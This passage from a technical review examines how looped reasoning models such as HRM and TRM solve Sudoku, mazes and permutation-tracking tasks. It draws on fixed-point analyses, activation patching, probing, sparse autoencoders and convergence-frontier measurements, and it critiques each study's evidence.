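A grid with fewer conflicts can have more wrong digits. Swapping two digits that share a row and a box in a solved grid gives E = 2, because two columns now contain a repeat. Correcting only one of them raises E to 3, because the other digit now repeats in its row, column and box. Correcting both brings E to 0. A procedure that accepted only changes that lower E could therefore get stuck two digits from the solution.

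In Ren and Liu's example, E also rises slightly on the way from the wrong fixed point to the right one before falling to zero. They consider it premature to say that HRM minimises E, and a two-dimensional slice through one puzzle's states is weak evidence that it does.

The existence of spurious fixed points has more support. *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* (2026) reports consistent results for TRM. *Resample the Answer* (2026) compares these fixed points to "bad basins" in TRM, which are regions that decode to wrong grids and that the recursion does not escape. *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* (2026) gives computer-assisted proofs, in 51 cases from small 4-by-4 Sudoku models, that changing the input can remove a wrong attracting fixed point.

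### From 55.0% to 96.9%

If HRM gets trapped, a different start may avoid the trap. Adding noise directly to the latent state mostly disrupted it, so Ren and Liu varied the input and the weights instead. They varied the input by relabelling the digits, for example swapping all the 1s and 4s, and then reversed the change in the answer. HRM treats the digits as unrelated symbols, so a relabelled puzzle is a new input. They varied the weights by using ten checkpoints, copies of the model saved at different points in the later half of one training run. They counted an attempt only if HRM's halting output signalled that it had finished, and chose the most common answer among those attempts.

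| Attempts at each puzzle | Original training | With easier puzzles added |
|---|---|---|
| One | 55.0% | 59.9% |
| Ten checkpoints | 64.2% | 79.3% |
| Nine relabelled copies | 73.2% | 78.4% |
| Checkpoints and relabelling | 85.4% | 96.9% |

Most of the gain comes from repeated attempts, since the better-trained model solves only 59.9% of puzzles in a single attempt. Training on the easier puzzles adds 4.9 points to single-attempt accuracy and 11.5 points with both kinds of repetition.

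Relabelling may help partly by making up for HRM's failure to learn that the digits are interchangeable. In *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models*, Freinschlag, Bertram and colleagues (2026) built a looped model that must give the same solution however the digits are labelled. The model outperformed earlier recurrent models on ordinary 9-by-9 Sudoku, even though voting over relabelled copies could not help it.

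### Is this guessing?

Ren and Liu give two main reasons for calling the model's behavior guessing. Most loops make no visible progress, and extra attempts help a lot, whereas a careful solver should gain less from them. Both observations would also fit a systematic search.

A standard backtracking solver fills in a blank, works out the consequences, and undoes its choice when it reaches a contradiction. While it explores a wrong branch, its grid stays partly wrong. Once it makes the right choice, the remaining digits may follow almost at once. A plot of its error would show a plateau and then a sudden drop, even though the solver had been ruling out options throughout.

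In *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning*, Lai, Bao and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation for the plateau. They studied several looped models, including TRM but not HRM, and found that the state lingers near saddle points, which attract it along some directions and repel it along others. On Sudoku, these points decode to nearly correct grids with repeated digits.

They also trained a small looped model to solve systems of eight linear equations. Early in training, its runs went smoothly to the nearest stable answer, which was usually wrong. After about 150,000 training steps, the wrong answers lost their stability and became saddle points, and the model began to solve the systems. Its runs now lingered near the saddle points, and these delays came from the variables that need several steps of elimination. In this model, lingering near wrong answers appeared together with the ability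 to solve multi-step problems. But the state eventually leaves a saddle point, so this does not explain HRM's permanent failures.

Gains from repeated attempts do not distinguish guessing from search either, because search can also benefit from restarts. *Bayes DistNet* (2020), which predicts how long solvers will run, explains that an early mistake can send a backtracking solver down a long dead end, and that random restarts reduce the wasted time. In *Counting-Based Search* (2014), however, restarts hurt every method tested on one type of problem.

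A neural network can show the same combination. *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026) graded Sudokus by chain depth, roughly the number of deductions that must be made in sequence. In its standard network, solution time rose with chain depth, with a rank correlation of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect match in order). Step-by-step deduction would produce this pattern, though long chains might slow other methods too. Trying 1,024 relabelled copies of each puzzle and keeping the most self-consistent answer still raised accuracy from 68.2% to 97.2%. In a second version, modelled on HRM and TRM, the correlation was only 0.32, and the first stage alone solved 80% of the puzzles.

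Ren and Liu's better evidence against systematic search is non-trivial failure, in which HRM can keep a grid with conflicts through all its remaining loops. A backtracking solver that found two 5s in the same row would undo an earlier entry. A trapped HRM is not making new guesses either. It has no randomness at test time, so running the same puzzle again gives the same result. Within a single run, its behaviour looks more like a local search, which improves a complete grid by small changes and can get stuck. "Repeated guessing" describes the vote over many runs better than the loops within one run.

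A sharper test would look at when the model solves each puzzle. Independent guesses should succeed about as often in loop 15 as in loop 2 on any given puzzle, while deduction should take longer on puzzles that need a longer chain of steps. Ren and Liu did not test for either pattern.

*Equilibrium Reasoners* (Huang, Geng and Kolter, 2026) tested longer runs separately from new attempts. In a single run, its looped model solved 86.4% of Sudoku-Extreme with 16 loops and 93.0% with 64. Adding 128 random starts and choosing the run that settled best raised this to 99.8%. The longer run alone removed about half of the failures. But the model adds a little random noise at each step, so a long run may also get unstuck by chance.

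### Recursion as policy improvement

Asadulaev, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Reasoning in TRMs is Secretly a Policy Improvement Operator*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, examined what a loop does to the probabilities of possible answers. If p(a) is the probability of answer a before the loop and q(a) the probability after it, the loop's effect on a is

A(a) = log q(a) − log p(a)

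Moving further in the loop's direction reduces the error exactly when A for the correct answer is above the average of A weighted by the model's current probabilities. A policy improvement step in reinforcement learning similarly shifts probability towards better actions.

Suppose a cell could be 5 or 8, each with 50% probability, and 5 is correct. A loop that changes the probabilities to 80% and 20% gives A(5) = 0.47 and A(8) = −0.92, so it helps. A loop that leaves both at 50% gives zero for each, and Asadulaev and colleagues would call it dead compute. In this view, HRM's plateau could be a series of loops with little effect, followed by one with a large effect. But the condition follows from algebra for any two sets of probabilities, so it identifies which loops help without explaining how the network finds the better answer.

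The evidence for dead compute comes from a new training method that gives each loop its own target, a partly masked solution with less masking each time. The method cut the number of times TRM runs its small network from 336 to 18. The model trained this way scored 40.0% on ARC-AGI-1, compared with 40.4% for the paper's copy of the full TRM. On a puzzle about placing queens on a chessboard, both methods reached 69%.

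This shows that the task does not need 336 runs of the network, but the original TRM may still have used them. When Asadulaev and colleagues cut TRM to 48 runs and kept its usual training method, its ARC-AGI-1 score fell to 27.1%. On Sudoku, they kept TRM's full computation, and their method learned more slowly but reached about the same accuracy. They therefore did not demonstrate dead compute on Sudoku.

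They also assume that repeated layers do worse than the same number of separate layers, but Huang and colleagues found the opposite on Sudoku-Extreme. A network of 42 separate blocks solved 2.6% of the test puzzles, while two blocks run 21 times solved 32.6%. Both networks had the same depth and solved about 94% of the training puzzles, so the advantage came from sharing weights rather than from extra steps.

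### Correct digits overwritten

In *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals*, Li, Muhtar and colleagues (October 2026) followed individual digits through much longer runs. They ran a version of TRM for 72 updates of 26 layers each. Accuracy peaked at 62.2% after 18 updates and fell to 58.1% by the end. Of the blanks TRM had filled correctly at update 36, it later changed 20.9% to a wrong digit at least once. The number of wrong cells rose by only 0.21 per puzzle, so many of these losses were temporary or offset by corrections elsewhere.

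Li and colleagues attribute the losses to the way each loop replaces the previous state. Their model, InfiLoop, moves only part of the way towards each new state:

hₜ = hₜ₋₁ + γₜ(zₜ − hₜ₋₁)

Here hₜ₋₁ is the state carried forward, zₜ is the new state that the block proposes, and γₜ is a step size between 0 and 1. The step is larger when the new state's learned score is high relative to those of earlier states, with older states counting less. With this change, the share of correct digits overwritten fell to 2.4%, and on the puzzles both models solved, InfiLoop kept every solution it had found.

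InfiLoop also kept improving well beyond the 504 layers used in training. It solved 90.9% of puzzles at 1,872 layers, 92.4% at 3,744 and 92.74% at 24,960, so the layers after 3,744 added only about one puzzle in 300. The headline figure of 97.9% on Sudoku-Extreme comes from a separate evaluation of the complete system.

The size of the original problem is also uncertain. Ordinary TRM fell to 58.1% in the first test but reached 83.65% at 24,960 layers in the longer one. These results are hard to reconcile, and Li and colleagues do not explain the difference.

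If later loops build on earlier deductions, protecting those deductions should raise accuracy, as it did here. But InfiLoop also protects finished solutions, and TRM lost 19.7% of its finished solutions within 36 updates of finding them. The experiments do not show how much of the gain comes from each kind of protection.

The step sizes do not show which mechanism the model uses either. They averaged about 0.40 while a puzzle was unsolved and jumped to 0.91 at the update that completed it. The learned score also fell steadily as the number of wrong cells rose, although nothing told the model at test time which cells were wrong. The model could be proposing whole grids and accepting the one that works, or gradually blending in part of every proposal. Removing the score from the trained model lowered accuracy from 90.9% to 84.8%, so most of the performance does not depend on it.

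A correct digit in an intermediate grid may be a lucky guess that the model never used, rather than a deduction. Activation patching is needed to determine whether later loops rely on the digit.

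## Information a model holds and information it uses: interventions on the Hierarchical Reasoning Model

HRM passes two latent states from loop to loop, and its scores do not show what either state contributes to the answer. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, changed the states partway through runs on Sudoku-Extreme and 30-by-30 mazes, using the trained models that HRM's designers released. They also tested whether HRM depends on the facts a probe can read from its states.

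### Four comparison models

Rodrigues and Kang first compared HRM with four networks of similar size, trained on the same Sudoku data and tested on 500 puzzles. The best of the four was a recurrent transformer, which runs eight ordinary layers 16 times and has a single latent state. It solved 51.4% of the puzzles, slightly more than HRM. A Universal Transformer, also with one latent state, solved 48.4%. A plain transformer, which runs its eight layers only once, solved at most 0.4%. A GRU, an older kind of recurrent network that reads the grid one cell at a time, solved none.

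HRM's hierarchy therefore seems unnecessary on Sudoku, as Ge and colleagues' flat model had already suggested. The recurrent transformer's small lead means little, because 51.4% was the best of four saved copies on these same 500 puzzles, and the other three solved between 25% and 35%. The gap to the plain transformer is much larger but has several possible causes, including that the recurrent transformer ran 16 times as many layers and that its training also corrected its answer after every loop.

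### Blanking, freezing and swapping the states

The table shows how accuracy changed, in percentage points, when Rodrigues and Kang interfered with one state. For Sudoku, accuracy is the share of all 81 cells that HRM gets right, normally about 80%. For mazes, it is the share of answers with a valid path from start to goal, normally 92% to 94%.

| Change to one state | Sudoku, high-level | Sudoku, low-level | Mazes, high-level | Mazes, low-level |
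|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank it in every loop | −19.3 | −19.3 | −32.5 | −8.5 |
| Blank it in the last loop only | −26.0 | at most 1 point lost | −38.5 | at most 4.5 points lost |
| Freeze it from the fifth loop on | −2.0 | +0.2 | +0.7 | +0.1 |
| Swap in another puzzle's state in the fifth loop | −60.6 | −2.3 | −0.8 | −43.2 |
| Swap in another puzzle's state in the last loop | −66.7 | −0.1 | −26 | 43 to 56 points lost |

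Blanking a state means setting it to zero. Blanking either state in every loop lowered Sudoku accuracy to 62.5%, close to the plain transformer's 61.9%. On both tasks, blanking the high-level state in the last loop alone lowered accuracy more than blanking it in every loop, possibly because the low-level state had developed alongside a normal high-level state and no longer fitted a blank one. The drop in accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how much information a state held. Blanking the high-level state in the first loop lowered Sudoku accuracy by only 6.8 points, since HRM had 15 more loops to rebuild it.

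Freezing a state holds it at its value from a chosen loop. HRM's output layer reads only the high-level state, so freezing that state for the rest of the run should have the same effect as stopping early. On Sudoku, freezing it after the first loop lowered accuracy by 9.1 points. Freezing the low-level state had almost no effect at any loop tested, although HRM did badly when that state was blank throughout. The puzzle enters HRM only through the low-level module, so the low-level state may mainly hold the clues, which never change. With the low-level state frozen, HRM has only one state that changes from loop to loop, like the recurrent transformer that matched HRM.

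Rodrigues and Kang also moved states between loops. Placing the high-level state from loop 10, 13 or 16 into loop 3 raised Sudoku accuracy by 0.6 to 0.8 points, and placing the state from loop 11 into the last three loops lowered it by 0.2 to 0.6 points. They take this as evidence of steady refinement, in which later states improve on earlier ones. But a state moved to an earlier loop also gets extra loops of processing, seven for the state from loop 10, and the state from loop 16 brought the smallest gain.

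The clearest result came from swapping states between puzzles, a technique called activation patching. When HRM received another Sudoku's high-level state, its answer moved towards the other puzzle, and it even changed some of its own clues. Accuracy fell to 18% after a swap in the fifth loop. HRM did not recover in the 11 remaining loops, even though it received its own puzzle again in each. The high-level state therefore carries the developing answer, and later loops depend on it. However, Rodrigues and Kang replaced the entire state, which would have the same effect on a model that found its answer early and then only preserved it, so the swap does not show that later loops make deductions from the state.

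On mazes, the low-level state mattered more for most of the run. Replacing it with the low-level state from another maze lowered the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 points from 92%, while replacing the high-level state in the same way did little harm until the last loop. Blanking the low-level state in a single loop never lowered the share by more than 4.5 points. HRM can apparently rebuild a missing low-level state but cannot correct a wrong one, so blanking alone would have made this state look unimportant. The test measured only whether the path was valid, so it does not show that HRM followed the other maze's route.

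Rodrigues and Kang tested one trained model per task, so these roles might differ if HRM were trained again. In *One Model, Two Roles*, Shen, Su and Kyrillidis (2026) trained a related model five times on each task. This model uses one network to update both states. In every run, the high-level state decoded to a complete answer and the low-level state left some cells undecided, but the effects of freezing a state varied between runs.

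### Reading a fact and removing it

Rodrigues and Kang next trained linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of the numbers in a state, to detect whether a cell's digit repeated in its row, column or box. After the last loop, the probes were about 88% accurate on either state. After the first loop, they were 74% accurate on the high-level state.

These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how accurate a constant guess would be, which Rodrigues and Kang do not report. Another of their probes predicted whether each digit was correct, with 82.5% accuracy. HRM gets about 82% of cells right, so a probe that always predicted "correct" would have done about as well. After the first loop, the probe's accuracy was 71.3% and HRM's was about 73%. The probe may have improved only because more digits were correct. The probes for repeated digits could have the same problem.

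To test whether HRM uses a fact, Rodrigues and Kang removed the probe's direction from the state:

z ← z − (z·w)w

Here w is the probe's list of weights, scaled to length 1, and z·w measures how far the state z extends along w. If z = (2, 1) and w = (0.6, 0.8), then z·w = 2, and the new state is (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). The removal always sets the probe's weighted sum to zero and leaves the part of z at right angles to w unchanged. HRM's state has 512 numbers per cell, so each removal takes away one of 512 directions.

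Removing the probes' directions from HRM's state changed its answers very little on Sudoku and mazes, and no more than removing random directions did. Rodrigues and Kang conclude that a fact can be read from HRM's state even if HRM's computation doesn't use it.

Researchers who study language models had given similar warnings about probes. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, warned that a powerful probe can learn a task by itself. Their control tasks give every word a random label, which a probe can learn only by memorising the words. A probe with one hidden layer identified parts of speech with 97.3% accuracy but also scored 92.8% on the random labels. A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels, so its success on parts of speech is better evidence about the model's states. *Information-Theoretic Probing for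 Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but objects that random labels can make the control task trivial and unlike real language.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether the language model BERT used the information that probes could read from its last layer. They removed the directions a probe used, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated this until no linear probe beat always guessing the most common label by more than one percentage point. For broad parts of speech, such as noun and verb, this meant removing 264 directions, which cut BERT's accuracy at predicting words from 94.1% to 61.9%. Removing 264 random directions cut it to 89.7%. Probes could also read where phrases began, with 85% accuracy against 59% for a constant guess, but removing that information did not reduce BERT's accuracy at predicting words. Across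 six properties, a probe's accuracy did not predict how much BERT relied on the property.

### What a failed removal can mean

The HRM test was much less thorough than amnesic probing because it did not keep removing directions until the fact was unreadable. Rodrigues and Kang trained probes from different random starting points and got different directions for the same fact, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.71 (1 would mean identical directions). Removing one of two such directions leaves about 70% of the other's length. Removing the direction from one probe could therefore leave the fact available to HRM.

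A probe can also find the wrong direction. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can mix in other features that correlate with the fact, even when the fact's own features would allow perfect accuracy. Removing the probe's direction may then leave some of the fact in place or damage something else the model needs, so a large effect would not prove that the model uses the fact either.

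Models can also use information that probes fail to find. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites a study by Nadaf of language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In 5 of 72 task-model combinations, adding a vector to the model's state steered its output even though the logit lens, a trained version of that lens, and a two-layer probe all failed to decode the answer.

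The choice of which facts to probe for made a large difference in another study of Sudoku. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained an ordinary eight-layer transformer on written solutions that fill in one cell at a time. Probes for the digit in each cell reached only 80% accuracy, while probes for whether a digit was already present in a given row, column or box were perfect in the middle layers. Kniazev and Fijalkow then took the digit the model was about to write in a cell and edited the state along three of the row, column and box probes' directions, marking that digit as already present in the cell's row, column and box. The edit changed the model's choice in 99% of cases.

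Rodrigues and Kang did not test these facts in HRM, and they deleted values from the state instead of replacing them with others. Despite their null result, HRM may still use Sudoku's rules in a form that their probes did not capture. But HRM never trained on written solving steps, so it may not represent the grid in the same way as a model that did.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder offers a way to find features without choosing the facts in advance. It is a small network that rewrites a state as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. In its standard form,

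f = max(0, Az + a)

ẑ = Bf + b

where f lists the strength of each feature and ẑ is the rebuilt state. Training adjusts A, B, a and b to make ‖z − ẑ‖² + λΣfᵢ as small as possible. The first term measures the error in the rebuilt state, and the second penalises active features.

Rodrigues and Kang trained an autoencoder with 2,048 features on HRM's states. They set 50 features to zero, rebuilt the state and let the run continue. If HRM relied mainly on a few strongly active features, removing them should have lowered accuracy far more than removing random ones. Removing the 50 most active features lowered Sudoku accuracy by 3.63 points, and removing 50 random ones lowered it by 3.40. On mazes, the losses were 2.99 and 3.35 points, respectively. On ARC-AGI-2, accuracy rose by 1.27 and 1.28 points.

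HRM's one-step gradient might have kept it from forming distinct features, so Rodrigues and Kang also trained a version with backpropagation through time. This method carries the gradient through every module run within an outer loop, but in their version the gradient still stops between outer loops. Removing the top 50 features from this model lowered its score by 29.64 points, and removing 50 random ones lowered it by 29.63. In an ordinary HRM trained for comparison, the drops were 1.59 and 1.37 points. They conclude that HRM's computation is spread across its state.

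The near-identical losses could simply come from rebuilding the state, which is never exact and may lower HRM's accuracy even when every feature is kept. Rodrigues and Kang compare their results with untouched runs, and their tables include no run with a rebuilt state and every feature kept. In the autoencoder they describe, 1,799 of the 2,048 features were active less than 0.1% of the time or never. If the random features came from the full list, about 44 of every 50 would have been almost never active, so removing them should have done very little and most of the loss would come from the rebuilding.

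The effect also varied erratically with the number of features removed. Removing 32 caused a drop of about 12 points, three times as large as the drop from removing 50 or 64. At 16, removing the top features did cause a larger drop than removing the random ones, 3.08 points against 2.13.

Sparse autoencoders may also miss the features that a model uses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) tested four designs on artificial data with known features, and three recovered only 7% to 9% of those features. On real networks, autoencoders that were partly fixed at random values did about as well as fully trained ones on causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). The HRM result is good evidence that a few strongly active autoencoder features do not account for most of the model's computation, but weak evidence that no compact mechanism exists.

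### How far a change to one cell spreads

Miyanishi and Morimura (2026), in *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*, tested HRM and TRM without having to identify features. They added random noise to the state at one cell v and measured the resulting change A(u, v) at every cell u. Their locality score is the share of the change that stays in a neighbourhood N(v):

L(v) = Σ_{u in N(v)} A(u, v) / Σ_u A(u, v)

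On Sudoku, the neighbourhood was the cell's 3-by-3 box, which contains 11.1% of the grid. In HRM, 37.4% of the change stayed in the box for the high-level state and 37.1% for the low-level state. Across both models and all three tasks, the high-level changes were at least as local as the low-level ones. One might expect them to spread further if the high-level module did the overall planning, as HRM's designers suggest. Shen and colleagues measured how far attention reached in their model and found that it reached further at the high level, so the result may depend on the model or the measure.

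Changes spread more widely as the updates repeated. In TRM on mazes, 58.0% of a high-level change stayed within one cell along the path during a single cycle of updates. Across cycles, the share fell to 3.9%, close to the 2.6% expected by chance.

A solver that applies Sudoku's rules should pass a change mainly to cells in the same row, column or box. When Miyanishi and Morimura left out the changed cell itself, they found that the effects of noise reached those cells about as much as expected by chance. Most of the 37% in the box is therefore probably the change in the original cell. They also calculated the effects of extremely small changes, which did show slight signs of the rules. In HRM's low-level updates, about 25% of the influence between cells ran along columns, compared with 7.5% expected by chance.

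Miyanishi and Morimura infer that Sudoku's rules are present in the state as a whole rather than in separate features. But adding noise is a crude test because it does not change one digit into another, such as a 5 into an 8. HRM may respond to that kind of change according to the rules and still react to noise with no particular pattern.

### Refinement and guessing

Rodrigues and Kang describe HRM's method as "constraint-aware iterative refinement", whereas Ren and Liu call it guessing. The evidence for refinement is mostly averages over many puzzles, which can improve steadily even if HRM solves individual puzzles suddenly, as Ren and Liu observed.

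Sudden solutions could also explain the result of the freezing test. HRM gets about 82% of cells right overall and solved 93 of 200 puzzles in one of Rodrigues and Kang's samples, so an unsolved grid has about a third of its cells wrong on average. The gain of about 9 points of accuracy after the first loop could come from a quarter of the puzzles going from a third wrong to completely right, with no improvement on the others.

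In the same sample of 200, the average size of the high-level state's updates fell from about 3.0 to 0.09 as the state settled for the solved puzzles, but the state kept moving for the failed ones. Rodrigues and Kang link this to Ren and Liu's spurious fixed points, but at a spurious fixed point the state would have settled on a wrong answer. Their failures look more like the wandering that Ren and Liu call trivial failure, although the state could have settled for some failed puzzles without this being visible in the average.

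The measurements are therefore compatible, and the disagreement is about how to describe them. "Refinement" is accurate for the average puzzle. "Constraint-aware" has less support because it rests partly on probes, and removing the directions they found made no difference. "Guessing" is misleading if it means a series of independent attempts, because the swaps showed that later loops depend heavily on the state they receive. However, HRM's failure to return to its own puzzle after a swap fits Ren and Liu's finding that the model can get stuck in a wrong state.

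A more decisive test would replace one digit that HRM had worked out with another plausible digit and check whether the cells that depend on it change to match. Identifying those cells is difficult in Sudoku, because a solver can usually reach the same digit by several routes and in many different orders.

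## Tasks with known steps: does each loop carry out one step

Because Sudoku has no fixed order of steps, researchers also train small looped models on artificial tasks in which a rule determines every intermediate value. They can look for each value inside the network and record the loop in which it first appears. In several of these models, the values appear in order. But the number of steps each loop carries out depends on training, and some models solve long problems with little sign of the intermediate values.

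### Three ways to track a shuffle

One common task is to track a shuffle. The model reads a list of moves that rearrange a few objects, and gives the arrangement after each move. Suppose three objects start in the order ABC, and the moves are to swap the first two, swap the last two, and then repeat both swaps. The arrangements are BAC, BCA, CBA and CAB. The order of the moves matters, because making the first two the other way round gives CAB instead of BCA.

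Mathematicians call these running results prefix products and call the set of all rearrangements of five objects the group S₅. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, point out that many other problems, such as evaluating a logical expression, reduce to tracking five or more objects.

A serial method applies one move at a time to the current arrangement, so n moves need about n steps. A parallel scan combines neighbouring moves in pairs, then pairs of pairs, so n moves need only about log₂ n rounds, or five for 32 moves. In the example, the first two moves together send the first object to the end, and so do the last two. Doing this twice turns ABC into BCA and then CAB.

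A constant-depth shortcut needs the same number of layers for a list of any length. With three objects, a model can represent every move as a rotation, a swap of the first two objects, or a rotation followed by that swap. It then counts the swaps modulo 2 and adds up the rotations modulo 3, reversing any rotation that comes after an odd number of swaps. Attention can compute these totals over the whole list at once, as the counting model did for parity.

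In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) proved that a transformer can use a scan for any task with a finite number of states. They also proved that a constant-depth shortcut exists when the group is solvable, which roughly means that it breaks down into modular counters. S₄, the 24 rearrangements of four objects, is solvable. S₅, the 120 rearrangements of five objects, is not, and neither is A₅, the 60 of those that take an even number of swaps.

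The complexity class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and manageable size can solve if their gates can count. NC¹ contains those that circuits of simpler gates can solve if the depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length. Whether the two classes are equal is an open question, though most researchers expect they are not. Tracking five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹, so a constant-depth shortcut for S₅ or A₅ would prove them equal. This does not restrict a looped model that runs more loops on longer lists, nor does it predict which of the possible methods training will find.

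Ordinary transformers seem to learn scans. Merrill and Sabharwal trained models with 6 to 24 layers on A₅ and found that they needed about 4.8 more layers each time the list's length doubled. Li, Guo and Andreas trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on S₃ and S₅. When they patched states layer by layer, the stretch of early positions that no longer mattered grew exponentially with depth, as it would in a scan. They found no evidence of step-by-step simulation.

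### Tests that come too late

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, trained about 170 looped models with up to 25 million weights, mostly on tasks of this kind. They first examined two common tests of looped models: skipping a loop and comparing one loop with the next. However a model reaches a fixed point, skipping any number of the remaining loops leaves the answer unchanged, and those loops all respond in the same way to small changes because they start from the same state.

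Suppose one model gets the answer by counting in the first loop, and another works it out step by step until loop 12. If both run for 16 loops, skipping loop 14 harms neither. Similarly, freezing HRM's states from the fifth loop on hardly changed its maze accuracy because HRM had mostly finished by then. The test doesn't show how the first four loops found the path.

Zhang and colleagues showed the problem in 64 models trained on parity and on adding 1 to a binary number. All had perfect accuracy at the lengths used in training, but their accuracy on longer inputs ranged from 0% to 100%. In the 50 models with enough solved examples to test, skipping a loop never made a model fail an example it had solved. Measures of similarity between loops did not predict which models would handle longer inputs either.

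The argument applies only to models whose state settles. In these 64 models, the state barely changed during the last third of the run, which is consistent with settling but does not prove that each model had reached a fixed point. Late measurements were still useful on A₅, where the similarity between consecutive loops helped to separate models that had learned the task from those that had failed.

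### When each answer stops changing

To study the earlier loops, Zhang and colleagues defined a convergence time for every position in the list:

τ(n, i) = min{k : ŷᵢᵗ = ŷᵢᵀ for every t ≥ k}

Here n is the number of moves, i is the position, T is the last loop, and ŷᵢᵗ is the output layer's answer at position i after loop t. If the answers at position 3 over six loops are ACB, BAC, CBA, CBA, CBA and CBA, then τ is 3. The measure uses only problems that the model solves, to separate how the model works from how often it fails.

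How the largest τ changes with n then indicates which method the model uses. The largest τ stays constant for a constant-depth shortcut, grows as log n for a scan, and grows in proportion to n for a serial computation.

Zhang and colleagues checked the measure on parity models that received one more bit in each loop and so had to work serially. As expected, the convergence time rose by 1.00 loop per bit. The shortcut controls are a weaker check. Zhang and colleagues describe them as flat, but report slopes of 0.39 to 0.41 over a narrow range of lengths for parity models with a fixed number of loops. The measure also records when an answer becomes readable, and the model may have computed it earlier in another form.

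### The number of steps in a loop

In every model that learned S₄ or A₅, the solved part of the list grew from the beginning by a nearly constant number of positions per loop. Zhang and colleagues call the edge of the solved part a computation frontier and write its speed as v. Position i is solved at about loop i/v, so the method is serial. S₄ can also be solved with a scan or a constant-depth shortcut, but the models learned neither.

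The speed was close to the lowest that would finish the list in time:

v ≈ n_train / T_train

where n_train is the number of moves in a training example and T_train is the number of loops that the model could use on it.

| Loops allowed for n moves | Speed needed | Speed on S₄ | Speed on A₅ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2n | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| n | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| n/2 | 2 | 2.00 | 1.90 |
| n/4 | 4 | 4.00 | about 2.5 |

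A loop therefore carries out one step when training allows one loop per step, and two steps when training allows half as many loops. When Zhang and colleagues took A₅ models with a speed of 1.0 and trained them further with far fewer loops, the speed rose to 2.0 in all four runs.

The rule has exceptions. Parity models never processed fewer than 1 to 1.5 positions per loop, however many loops they had, perhaps because combining an extra bit takes almost no computation. Zhang and colleagues also present the rule as a regularity rather than a law of training, since they did not show that faster solutions were equally easy to learn.

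They attribute the serial method to weight sharing, because ordinary transformers learn scans on the same tasks. Their comparison gives less clear support for this. On S₄ lists of 64 moves, a looped model scored 21%, while a stack of 12 separate layers scored 15% with the same number of weights and 26% with the same width. These accuracies do not show which method the separate layers used.

### One case in numbers

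A model that uses the frontier method solves one position per loop, so stopping it after 8 loops on a list of 32 moves should leave exactly the first quarter solved. None of the other methods would give this result. A scan that completes one round per loop, for example, would solve half the list after 4 loops and all of it after 5. The table compares these predictions with Zhang and colleagues' results for lists of 32 moves, the longest used in training.

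| Loops run at test time | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 24 | 32 | 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted, one position per loop | 13% | 25% | 38% | 50% | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Predicted, one round of a scan per loop | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| S₅ model, trained with 32 loops | 13% | 26% | 38% | 51% | 78% | 99% | not given |
| S₄ model, trained with about 8 loops | 38% | 69% | 95% | 97% | 91% | 85% | 78% |

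The S₅ model's accuracy was within three percentage points of the serial prediction at every stage. On lists of 64 moves, twice the training length, its accuracy followed the prediction up to 32 loops, where it got 51% of positions right. After 48 loops it got 64% right, below the predicted 75%.

The S₄ model had too few loops in training to finish a list of 32. It got 69% of positions right with the usual 8 loops and 97% with 16, although it had never run that long in training. The extra loops corrected the late positions, which the model had got wrong throughout training, so memorised answers could not explain the improvement. Models of this kind typically advance 2.0 positions per loop, so the frontier should reach the end after about 16 loops. The fit is looser than for S₅, since two positions per loop would give only 25% after 4 loops and 50% after 8.

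With further loops, the S₄ model's accuracy then fell back to 78% by loop 48, another case of overthinking. Some models lost far more, including A₅ models retrained with fewer loops, which fell from 76% at 16 loops to 13% at 48. Stopping at n/v loops, when the frontier should reach the end, avoided most of this loss.

*Rotate the Loop* (2026) reports that looped models trained on A₅ and S₅ improved with extra loops at test time. In *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026), a single trial run on the symmetries of a square gained about one correct position per loop, although it never reached the accuracy set as its training target.

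### Damage on either side of the frontier

Zhang and colleagues used activation patching to test whether the frontier matters to the computation. They replaced the state at one position after one loop and let the model continue. Positions the frontier had already passed kept their answers, but the resulting error spread to those it had not yet reached. The boundary between the two groups moved at the speed v that the researchers had measured separately.

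Later positions therefore depend on earlier results until the frontier passes them. Zhang and colleagues also stress that damage never spread to earlier positions, but this may have been inevitable. Their main models have no position encoding, so they can represent the order of the moves only if each position attends only to earlier ones, which would prevent errors from spreading backward.

The models differed in whether they repaired the damaged position. In three of the four that Zhang and colleagues tested, a solved position stayed wrong after the swap in at least 95% of cases. The fourth, an A₅ model, restored the right value in 98% of cases. When they gave this model the solved part of another list, it returned to its own answers at 99% of positions. So when a swap leaves the final answer unchanged, the model may be recomputing its intermediate results rather than ignoring them.

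This serial behaviour is less surprising because training used the correct arrangement after every move as a target. Training therefore rewarded the models for computing all the intermediate values, though it did not specify the loop in which each should appear.

### What a model can represent and what it can learn

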